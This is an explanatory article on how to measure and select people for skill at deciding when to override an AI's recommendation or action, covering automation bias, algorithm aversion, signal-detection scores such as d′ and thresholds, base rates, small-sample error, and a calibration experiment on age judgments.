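# Measuring and selecting for skill at knowing when to override an AI

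## The decision to override an AI

People who work with an AI system often make the final decision about what it produces. To override an AI is to reject or replace its recommendation, answer or action after seeing it. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug after reading a computer's warning against it, a judge sets aside a risk score, or a programmer refuses to let an AI agent run a command. An overseer is a person whose job includes deciding whether an AI's output or action stands. Anyone who hires overseers has reason to ask whether some people make these decisions better than others, whether the difference is more than ordinary skill at the work, and whether a test could detect it in advance.

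The decision is now routine in software development. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical moment. Midway through a task, a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write code and act on the programmer's computer) asks for permission to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. The programmer approves or rejects it. Suppose the command deletes a folder labelled as old test data. If the folder is junk, the programmer should approve. Rejecting the command in that case is a false override, which delays the work by perhaps ten minutes. But if the folder holds the only copy of a customer's records, rejecting the command catches an error that approval would miss.

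| | The person accepts | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Correct acceptance | False override (under-reliance) |
| **The AI is wrong** | Missed error (over-reliance) | Caught error |

Researchers have other names for the same four cells. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, uses "correct adherence", "detrimental overriding", "detrimental adherence" and "corrective overriding". In a yes-or-no task, a person can reach the right decision only by accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice. When there are more than two possible answers, a person can recognize that the AI is wrong and still choose another wrong answer.

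Accepting a wrong output and overriding a right one are seldom equally harmful, so a sensible programmer needs less doubt to refuse a deletion than to refuse a font change. The amount of doubt a person needs before overriding is their override threshold. Discrimination is how well a person's overrides separate wrong outputs from right ones, regardless of how many they make. A programmer who refuses every command never misses an error but has no discrimination, because they refuse the right commands too.

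### Why skill at the task may not be enough

Solo skill, meaning how well a person does the task without AI, gives them an answer to compare with the AI's, but it does not settle which to use when the two differ. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases the person alone would get 80 right and the AI 90, with independent errors. They would disagree on about 26 cases, with the AI right in 18 and the person right in 8. Someone who always kept their own answer would get 80 right, someone who always deferred to the AI would get 90, and someone who chose correctly in every disagreement would get 98. The person can improve on the AI's score only by overriding it in those 8 cases, which they have to pick out from the 26 where the AI looks wrong to them.

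To decide whether to override an AI, a person must judge how likely the AI is to be right in this case, how likely their own answer is to be right, and which answer deserves more weight. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar list from earlier models of reliance: the perceived correctness of the AI, the perceived correctness of oneself, and the stakes. Private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the AI lacks, can settle the decision immediately. For example, a programmer needs little skill to refuse an AI's proposal to delete a folder if they remember copying customer records into it last week.

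The person also has to check what the AI is doing. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Expertise helps most with interpretation, but it doesn't help a programmer who clicks "approve" without looking at the command.

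In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are self-reports, and a hasty approval is not always wrong, but careful review of code apparently did not carry over to careful review of the actions that produced it.

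*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. An employer who watched the two groups only on cases that the AI got right would have seen almost no difference between them.

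### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and the tendency to do so is called automation bias. The idea comes from aviation research of the 1990s, much of it by the psychologist Linda Skitka with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. On six occasions the aid gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 for students who had no aid. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events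 overall, about 89% against 84%, so the aid was worth having despite these errors. They followed it without fully trusting it, estimating its reliability at around 82% when it was really 94%. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust.

Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting an output that is right. Its best-known form is algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed 20 studies in which statistical formulas out-predicted human experts, yet for decades afterwards people went on preferring the experts. Dietvorst and his colleagues asked participants to forecast, for example, how well business students would do, and then to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model's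 forecasts of student success correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. But participants who had watched the model work, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The aversion is not universal. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites Logg and colleagues, who found conditions under which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's, and Castelo and colleagues, who found more aversion in subjective tasks. The 2015 experiments also asked for a single choice that covered all the forecasts to come, so they measured wholesale rejection of a tool rather than case-by-case decisions to override it.

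Both names describe where people generally set the threshold, not whether some people are better than others at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

### Three rival answers

If some people override an AI better than others, the simplest explanation is that they are better at the task itself and so notice more of the AI's mistakes. The experience gradient among the radiologists fits this explanation, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong AI outputs. If the explanation is right, ranking people by their unaided accuracy should reproduce the ranking by override quality, and people with equal solo skill should show no lasting differences in how well they override. An employer could then select applicants by testing only their unaided skill at the task.

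Another possibility is that overriding an AI well depends on general calibration and intelligence. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. People who know when they are guessing would also know when to defer, whether the advice comes from a person or a machine. If so, a confidence test and a reasoning test, both taken without AI, would explain the differences in overriding that solo skill does not. People who are good at overriding an AI should also make good use of advice from human colleagues.

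The remaining explanation is that overriding an AI well is a separate skill, perhaps a sense of what AI systems are likely to get wrong and what they cannot know. If so, people with equal solo skill, calibration and intelligence should still differ in how well they override, and those differences should persist when they are tested again on another day.

Some early results suggest that using AI well depends on a separate ability of some kind. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They found that ability with AI was distinct from ability alone, and that skill at inferring what others know predicted only ability with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports the statistical comparison behind this distinction, a gain in predictive fit about five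 times its standard error. In a pilot study with a real-money prediction market, Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, found that perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity distinguished the people who used AI well, while raw cognitive ability did not, which is evidence that intelligence alone doesn't explain the skill.

However, both studies measured collaboration as a whole. A person can gain a lot from an AI by asking it better questions and giving it better information, without ever rejecting a wrong answer. The results therefore make a separate ability to work with AI more plausible, but they don't establish the narrower ability to override it.

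### What it takes to show that a competence exists

A test must first be reliable, meaning that it gives the same person roughly the same score twice. This is hard to achieve here because wrong outputs are usually rare. If a session contains six AI errors, one lucky guess moves a person's score by a sixth of the scale. In Skitka's second flight experiment, the aid also gave six wrong directives. If everyone had been equally likely to follow each of them, chance alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 1.2. The actual figure within the three training groups ranged from 1.6 to 2.1, so there were probably real differences between the participants, at least within one session. It is unclear whether those differences would have lasted a month. It is also unclear whether they reflected skill at overriding, since a student who ignored the aid altogether would have scored perfectly.

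The score must also measure something that other tests miss. Incremental validity is how much a test improves the prediction of job performance beyond the tests already in use. Suppose that a firm's test of solo skill accounts for 25% of the variation in later performance, and that adding an override test raises this to 30%. The incremental validity is the extra five points, and the firm has to decide whether they are worth an afternoon of each applicant's time. *Automation induced complacency potential* reports incremental validity for a set of questionnaire items about attitudes to monitoring automation. The items were distinct from measures of the general propensity to trust, correlated with complacency at −0.42, and improved the prediction of complacency beyond all the other individual measures in the study. However, the study measured hypothetical complacency, whereas a hiring test needs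 to predict how well people catch errors and leave good outputs alone at work, months after the test.

Transfer means that people who do well with one task and one AI system also do well with others. There is good reason to doubt that skill at overriding AI transfers. A radiologist may override one program well because years of use have taught her which shadows it misreads, and that knowledge loses its value when the hospital installs a different program. A skill worth selecting for would have to carry over to the new program. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, suggests comparing whether existing measures give similar results for similar people in different task settings. It also notes that studies often ignore task difficulty, although people without expertise rely on AI more as tasks become more complex. Two tests of unequal difficulty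 could therefore rank the same people differently even if their underlying ability were stable.

### Trait, skill or working conditions

A reliable difference between people may still not be permanent. Selecting people would be justified if the difference reflects a stable trait, training them if it reflects a skill that can be taught, and changing the job if it results from working conditions.

There are some signs that people have lasting habits in how they oversee AI. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. But the study measured autonomy only once, and it did not measure whether developers overrode their agents at the right moments. In contrast, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from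 Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's reliance on AI advice in an event-planning task had no relation to age, gender, education or employment, and suggests that reliance may depend on momentary assessments of the advice.

Training can reduce how often people follow an automated aid's wrong advice. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about the typical errors people make with automation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, against 3.84 after ordinary instructions. Ordering students to verify every directive did not reliably help. Practice may need feedback to be useful. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 had conditions that gave participants feedback on the right answers. With such feedback,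 people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it slightly worse. The evidence is tentative because no study had varied the feedback experimentally, but it suggests that much of the laboratory literature has measured beginners who had little chance to improve.

Conditions also affect decisions to override an AI, and their effects can be mistaken for differences in ability. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency arises in both experts and novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that practitioners' scrutiny of agents varied with time pressure, trust and the importance of the task.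 They warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

Being watched can make people work less accurately with an AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which the AI alone was 85% accurate and some workers beat that figure with its help. When others could see how much workers relied on the AI, one in four of those who would otherwise have beaten it no longer did. An applicant may well do better on an override test taken in private than in an office where colleagues can see the screen.

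## How to score override decisions

Suppose two overseers each review the same 200 yes-or-no outputs from an AI that is right 90% of the time, so 180 outputs are right and 20 are wrong. Overseer A catches 60% of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct outputs. Overseer B catches 30% of the errors and overrides 2% of the correct outputs. An employer choosing between them needs a score, but some of the scores researchers commonly use rank A higher and others rank B higher.

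### Override rates and accuracy

The simplest score is the override rate, but it doesn't measure skill. A overrides 30 outputs (12 wrong and 18 right), or 15%, and B overrides about 10, or 4.8%. Someone who overrode 30 outputs at random would have the same rate as A but would catch only about three of the 20 errors.

Researchers often report two measures related to the override rate, which are how often people's final decisions agree with the AI and how often people switch to the AI's answer after first giving a different one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found each measure in eight of the 22 experiments it covers. Agreement is especially hard to interpret, because people can agree with an AI without relying on it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from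 a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. Participants' final answers matched the AI's 73% of the time, but those who had to answer before seeing the advice switched in only 35% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. Much of the agreement came from people who already had the same answer as the AI.

Accuracy with the AI is the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments. On this score A gets 87% and B gets 91.2%. A person who accepts everything gets 90% and so outranks A without making any judgments. Accuracy with the AI also depends heavily on solo skill. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Where the same people had worked both with and without AI, their solo accuracy strongly predicted their accuracy with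 AI. An employer who ranks applicants by accuracy with the AI may therefore learn little more than a test without AI would have shown.

Subtracting each person's solo accuracy doesn't fix this, because gain over solo work favors people who are bad at the task. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone gains 30 points by accepting everything from a 90% accurate AI, while a colleague who is right 85% of the time gains only five points by doing the same, though neither has shown any skill at overriding. People who do unusually badly in the solo round through bad luck will also tend to improve in the next round anyway.

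An employer who could simply let the AI run unsupervised will care more about the gain over the AI alone. In a task with two options, every caught error turns a wrong answer into a right one, and every false override does the reverse. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the person catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the person overrides. Then:

gain over the AI alone = *p*·*h* − (1 − *p*)·*f*

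For A this is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.1, a loss of three percentage points. For B it is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.02, a gain of 1.2 points. A overrides wrong outputs at six times the rate of right ones, but still loses accuracy because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones. Losses like A's are common. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a growing body of research in which people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, and predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves.

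If all mistakes are equally harmful, this gain equals the overseer's value to the employer. It is less useful as a measure of skill, because it depends on both how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they override.

### Scoring only the disagreements

Another approach is to record the person's own answer before showing the AI's, and then to score only the cases where the two differ. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain the most common version, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It consists of a pair of rates:

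- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A perfect overseer scores 100% on both rates. The two have to be read together, because someone who always ignores the AI scores 100% on self-reliance and zero on AI reliance. Across the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but they switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time. They mostly stuck to their first answer whether or not it was right, so the 80% alone would overstate how well they judged when to override the AI.

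Solo skill still affects these rates, because it determines which cases count. Suppose the person's errors and the AI's are independent. In 200 cases with a 90% accurate AI, a person who is right 80% of the time alone gets 36 chances to switch to a right answer and 16 chances to resist a wrong one. For a person who is right 60% of the time alone, the figures are 72 and 12. The stronger person's 36 cases are also likely to be harder, since someone good at the task got them wrong.

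The pair of rates also leaves out every case in which the person and the AI start with the same answer. Von Felten and colleagues note that nobody can tell in these cases whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. But these cases include the errors that the person and the AI share, which are probably the hardest to catch. Someone who at first agrees with a wrong output, then checks again and rejects it, gets no credit.

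Asking for a first answer may also change the behavior the test is meant to measure. Spillner and colleagues compared people who answered first with people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Those who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting wrong advice. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found the opposite, so the effect probably depends on the task. Either way, an applicant's score on a test with first answers may not predict performance well in a job where the AI's output is already on the screen.

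### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone was present, offers a way to separate skill from willingness to override. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who watch for faulty AI outputs. In the standard model, each output causes the overseer some amount of doubt, which follows one bell curve for right outputs and another for wrong ones. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but the curves overlap, so some right outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer overrides whenever the doubt passes a threshold.

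Discrimination is then the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It is called d′ ("d-prime"), and an employer can calculate it from the share of AI errors caught and the share of correct outputs overridden:

d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.53. For B, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(2%) is −2.05, which also gives 1.53. A d′ of zero means the person overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

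The same two numbers give the override threshold, usually written *c*:

*c* = −½ [z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

A's threshold is 0.51 and B's is 1.29. At zero, a person misses errors and overrides correct outputs at the same rate, and higher values mean that they need more doubt before they override. (Berger and colleagues apply the formulas to accepting advice instead of overriding it, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the threshold.)

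So A and B are equally good at telling the AI's wrong outputs from its right ones, and differ only in how much doubt they need before they override it. An employer who hired B for the higher accuracy would be selecting for a habit that A could perhaps adopt if asked. The table compares them with three other people who review the same 200 outputs.

| | Outputs overridden | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Accuracy | Gain over the AI alone | d′ |
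|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0 | undefined |
| Overrides 15% at random | 15% | 15% | 15% | 78% | −12 points | 0 |
| Overseer A | 15% | 60% | 10% | 87% | −3 points | 1.53 |
| Overseer B | 4.8% | 30% | 2% | 91.2% | +1.2 points | 1.53 |
| Always keeps own answer (80% right alone) | 26% | 80% | 20% | 80% | −10 points | 1.68 |

The last row shows a serious problem with d′. This person never considers whether the AI might know better, yet has the highest d′ in the table. Anyone who is good at the task will disagree with wrong outputs more often than with right ones, so d′ calculated over all cases partly measures solo skill.

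Calculating d′ from the disagreements alone, as Berger and colleagues do, fixes this. The person in the last row overrides the AI in every disagreement, whether it is right or wrong, and so shows no discrimination. People do poorly by this stricter standard. In the pooled data from the ten datasets, they rejected 80% of wrong advice and 66% of right advice, which implies a d′ of only about 0.43. With a neutral threshold and equal amounts of right and wrong advice, someone at that level would decide correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

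The same datasets contain a real counterpart to A and B. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. This was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice directly. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong, which implies a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than 0.43. Most of the improvement came from siding with the AI more often, which raised accuracy because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The researchers attribute people's poor results to both weak discrimination and reluctance to take advice, but on these pooled figures a change of threshold alone would have produced most of the improvement.

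They also found no systematic differences in discrimination or threshold between strong and weak solo performers. This hints that skill at resolving disagreements does not simply follow from skill at the task. The evidence is weak because they averaged people's rates within each group before calculating d′, and in four of the ten datasets different people worked with and without AI, so no individual had a score.

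*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar separation but expresses the results as lost performance. Take the earlier example of 100 cases, in which the person would get 80 right alone and 98 with perfect choices in the 26 disagreements. Suppose the person accepts the AI's answer in eight of the 26, and the AI is right in six of those eight. The person then gets 84 right. Someone who also accepted eight, but chose them perfectly, would get 88. So the person loses ten points by accepting too rarely and another four by accepting in the wrong cases.

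This method can overturn an experiment's original conclusion. Bansal and colleagues had people answer four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. They suspected that explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that people did accept the AI's answers too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting answers in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Even perfect choices between the AI's judgments and people's own would have barely improved on the AI alone, so the experiment was poorly suited to measuring skill at overriding.

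One weakness is that the ideal score of 98 assumes someone could know in every case which answer was right. Guo and colleagues recognize this and also calculate a lower ideal by grouping similar cases. They also object to judging decisions purely in hindsight. If a person accepts an output that is 95% likely to be right and it turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, even though the decision was sensible. The same objection applies to d′. Such bad luck averages out over thousands of cases, but it may not over 20 errors.

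A person's d′ depends on the test conditions as well as their skill. Gaube and colleagues note that a badly designed interface or too little time can stop overseers from noticing the relevant cues. Obvious errors will also produce a higher d′ than subtle ones. Employers can compare two applicants only if both face the same AI, errors and interface.

### How the AI's error rate changes the best threshold

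Now suppose the AI improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, while A and B catch errors and override correct outputs at the same rates as before. The AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. A catches six of them but also overrides 99 correct outputs, so accuracy falls from the AI's 99% to 89.7%. B catches three and overrides about 20 correct outputs, for an accuracy of 97.3%. Both now lower accuracy compared with using the AI alone, although neither has become less skilled.

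If all mistakes are equally bad, overriding helps only when *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, the number of right outputs for every wrong one. *h*/*f* must exceed 9 when the AI errs in 10% of cases and 99 when it errs in 1%. A's ratio is 6 and B's is 15, so A improves on the AI only if the AI's error rate is above about 14%, and B only if it is above about 6%.

The best threshold also depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error and *F* the cost of a false override, and let *q* be the probability that this particular output is wrong, given everything the overseer has noticed. Accepting has an expected cost of *q*·*M*, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)·*F*. The overseer should override when

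*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed error does as much harm as a false override, overriding is the better choice whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If a missed error does 50 times as much harm, a 2% chance of error is enough to justify overriding.

The overseer's starting point for *q* should be the AI's error rate, which the evidence in the case then raises or lowers. The rarer the errors, the stronger the evidence must be. In the bell-curve model, the best threshold is

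*c* = ln[ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*) ] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal costs and a 10% error rate, someone with a d′ of 1.53 should have a threshold of 1.44. B, at 1.29, is nearly there, and a perfect adjustment would raise the pair's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.3%. With a 1% error rate the best threshold is 3.0. At that level the overseer would catch barely one error in a hundred and add about one right answer in every 22,000 cases, and might as well approve everything.

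The consequences of mistakes can reverse this result. Suppose that A and B decide whether to approve the actions of a coding agent that is wrong 1% of the time. A false override wastes ten minutes, and a missed error takes 500 minutes, about a working day, to repair. Over 1,000 actions, mistakes waste 83 hours if everything is approved, 62 hours if B is the overseer, and 50 hours if A is. A is now the better person to hire, with a threshold of 0.51 that is close to the new best threshold of 0.45.

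People may find it hard to adjust their threshold this way because they tend to give too little weight to how common something is, a bias called base-rate neglect. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate it with breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease. Even doctors often guess a much higher figure. Similarly, if an AI errs 1% of the time, an overseer who catches 80% of its errors and overrides 10% of its correct outputs will be wrong in more than nine in ten of their overrides. Rare errors are also easy to overlook, as happens in baggage screening.

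An AI's overall error rate can be misleading because some kinds of output may be much less reliable than others. For the same reason, a single threshold for overriding the AI is rarely the best one. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with help from an AI. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases, which made it harder for people to rely on it appropriately. Ideally, people using that version would have needed less doubt to override a diagnosis of dengue than a diagnosis of a cold.

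### How few errors a sample holds

Every measure that uses *h* is imprecise when there are few errors. A's catch rate of 60% is based on only 20 errors, so its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 11 percentage points, and A's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 38% to 82%. The estimate of d′ is just as uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.3. More than four-fifths of that uncertainty comes from the 20 errors, even though the other 180 cases took up most of A's time.

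A would have to face 96 errors to reduce the standard error of the catch rate to five percentage points. That would take about 960 ordinary cases if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 9,600 if it is wrong 1% of the time. An employer can shorten the test by adding known errors, but this raises the error rate, which changes the threshold applicants should use.

Laboratory experiments usually contain even fewer errors. Each participant in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues saw four, so a person's over-reliance score could take only five values, from zero to four. That is enough to compare the averages of two groups of 150 people, which was the purpose of the experiment, but it would be nearly useless for ranking individuals.

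Small samples cause another problem for d′, because a person who catches every error has an *h* of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. With the correction, catching four out of four errors counts as 90%, and catching 20 out of 20 counts as 98%. The longer test gives a d′ about 0.7 higher for the same perfect record, so comparing scores from tests of different lengths can be misleading.

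### Several options, or no agreed answer

With more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. If *a* is the share of caught errors that the person replaces with the right answer, the gain over the AI alone becomes *p*·*h*·*a* − (1 − *p*)·*f*. If B does a multiple-choice task with a 90% accurate AI and corrects half of the errors B catches, B's gain of 1.2 points becomes a loss of 0.3 points. B would need to correct 60% of them to break even.

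When a person has to replace a wrong answer, the gain from overriding the AI also depends on how well they can do the task alone. A test can separate this skill from the decision to override by recording whether the person rejected the output and, separately, what they replaced it with. For some jobs, only the rejection matters. A programmer who stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder prevents the harm even if they have no better command to suggest.

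Many language model outputs cannot be marked simply right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that they may be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices, creative work and ethical judgments, which have no clear standard for a correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that researchers had mostly developed measures of reliance for classification tasks with fixed answers, and had hardly explored how to measure it for generative AI. People may also disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues want overseers to catch unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but people who agree on the facts of a case may disagree about whether a decision was fair.

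How researchers handle ambiguous outputs can change the results. One of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used comes from an experiment in which ChatGPT checked news headlines. It was unsure about 65% of the true ones, and the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, which put its accuracy at 52%. Under that coding, a reader who correctly believes one of these headlines counts as having resisted wrong advice, even though the model never gave a verdict.

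A test can sometimes score the parts of an output that have a definite answer. There is no single correct way to write a legal brief, for example, but the cases it cites either exist or they don't. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a brief with six citations that a language model had made up. A test could count the invented citations an applicant finds and the real ones they wrongly reject, then calculate d′ as usual. This test would not show whether the applicant can recognize a weak argument.

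### Fragmented measures and trust questionnaires

Researchers have not settled on any of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes them as "still fragmented". Of its 22 experiments, 13 reported how often people accepted wrong advice, but only eight reported how often they rejected right advice. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Two experiments could also report different levels of over-reliance from identical behavior, because they define over-reliance differently. Ten of the experiments followed a traditional approach, which counts a person as over-relying if they reach a wrong answer alone, see that the AI agrees, and keep it. Another ten followed the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes such cases.

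Asking people how much they trust the AI would be much quicker than counting their decisions, and trust questionnaires are very common. The most popular one dates from 2000 and was written for automation in general. Researchers often combine its 12 items, seven about trust and five about distrust, into a single score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. A single score fitted the answers poorly. Trust and distrust behaved as two separate factors, so a person could be high or low on both at once. Researchers also frequently reword the items to suit AI but, according to Scharowski and colleagues, seldom check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

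Even a sound questionnaire would measure trust, not reliance, and the two are only loosely related. In the experiment on student dropouts, trust ratings correlated at only 0.25 with both how often people agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer. Participants who said they knew the subject well reported more trust but did not rely on the AI more than the others did.

The true correlation may be stronger than 0.25, because each participant's agreement rate was based on only 15 cases. Chance alone would have given the rates a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual standard deviation was 12.5. Most of the differences between participants could therefore have been noise, which would limit how strongly the rates could correlate with anything else.

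Even a perfect correlation would not make the questionnaires a measure of discrimination, which depends on doubting the right outputs and accepting the rest. A trust rating is a single judgment about the whole system, so at best it would indicate a person's threshold for overriding. Two applicants could report the same trust and override the same number of outputs, even if one of them chose the outputs at random.

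## Laboratory experiments on who makes good use of AI advice

### Calibration and the gain from AI

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, ran an experiment based on the age judgments that store clerks make when selling alcohol. They showed 732 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Half of the faces belonged to people aged 16 to 19, and half to people aged 23 to 26. For half of the photographs, 493 randomly chosen participants also saw an AI's estimate. The researchers told them that the AI was calibrated, and that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the experiment.

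The photographs without AI advice gave each participant two scores. Ability is the share of faces for which the participant's estimate fell on the right side of 50%. Calibration compares this share with the participant's average confidence, meaning the probability they gave to whichever answer they favored:

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

A perfect score is zero. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right only 65% of the time scores −15 points, as does someone who is 65% confident and right 80% of the time. Overconfidence was much more common than underconfidence. Among people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

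Participants who guessed ages without AI advice were right 65.5% of the time, and the advice raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. People of low ability gained more than those of high ability, but among people of equal ability, each standard deviation of calibration added about 1.4 points to the gain. According to these estimates, someone one standard deviation below average in ability and one above average in calibration gained nearly 10 points from the AI, while someone with the opposite profile gained less than three. Calibration made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people who worked without AI, so it was not just another measure of skill at guessing ages.

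An employer whose staff will all work with AI cares more about their final accuracy than about how much the AI improves it. Adding up the regression estimates gives a difference in accuracy with AI advice of about 1.8 points per standard deviation of ability and about 1.5 per standard deviation of calibration. A standard deviation on a short reasoning test predicted a difference of only about 0.2 points once ability and calibration were accounted for. This supports the idea that calibration matters for using AI well, but gives little support to the idea that general intelligence does.

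Most participants who saw the AI's estimates still used them badly, and 68% would have done better by copying them. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

### Threshold or discrimination?

Caplin and colleagues also analyzed the photographs the AI got right separately from those it got wrong. The more confident participants did relatively badly when the AI was right, and the less confident ones did relatively badly when it was wrong. Differences in the override threshold would produce this pattern, because overconfident people need too little doubt about the AI before they override it and so make false overrides, while underconfident people need too much and so miss errors. Better discrimination would help with both kinds of photograph.

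The calibration score is also more likely to reflect the threshold because it averages over all the photographs. Suppose one person reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. Another reports 90% confidence in half of their answers and 50% in the rest, and is right 90% and 50% of the time, respectively. Both have perfect calibration scores, but only the second person knows which answers to give up when the AI disagrees.

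Participants gave a single estimate after seeing the AI's and could move partway toward it, so the experiment could not count overrides directly. It therefore shows that knowing your own average accuracy helps you use an AI, but not that some people are better at recognizing which of the AI's answers are wrong.

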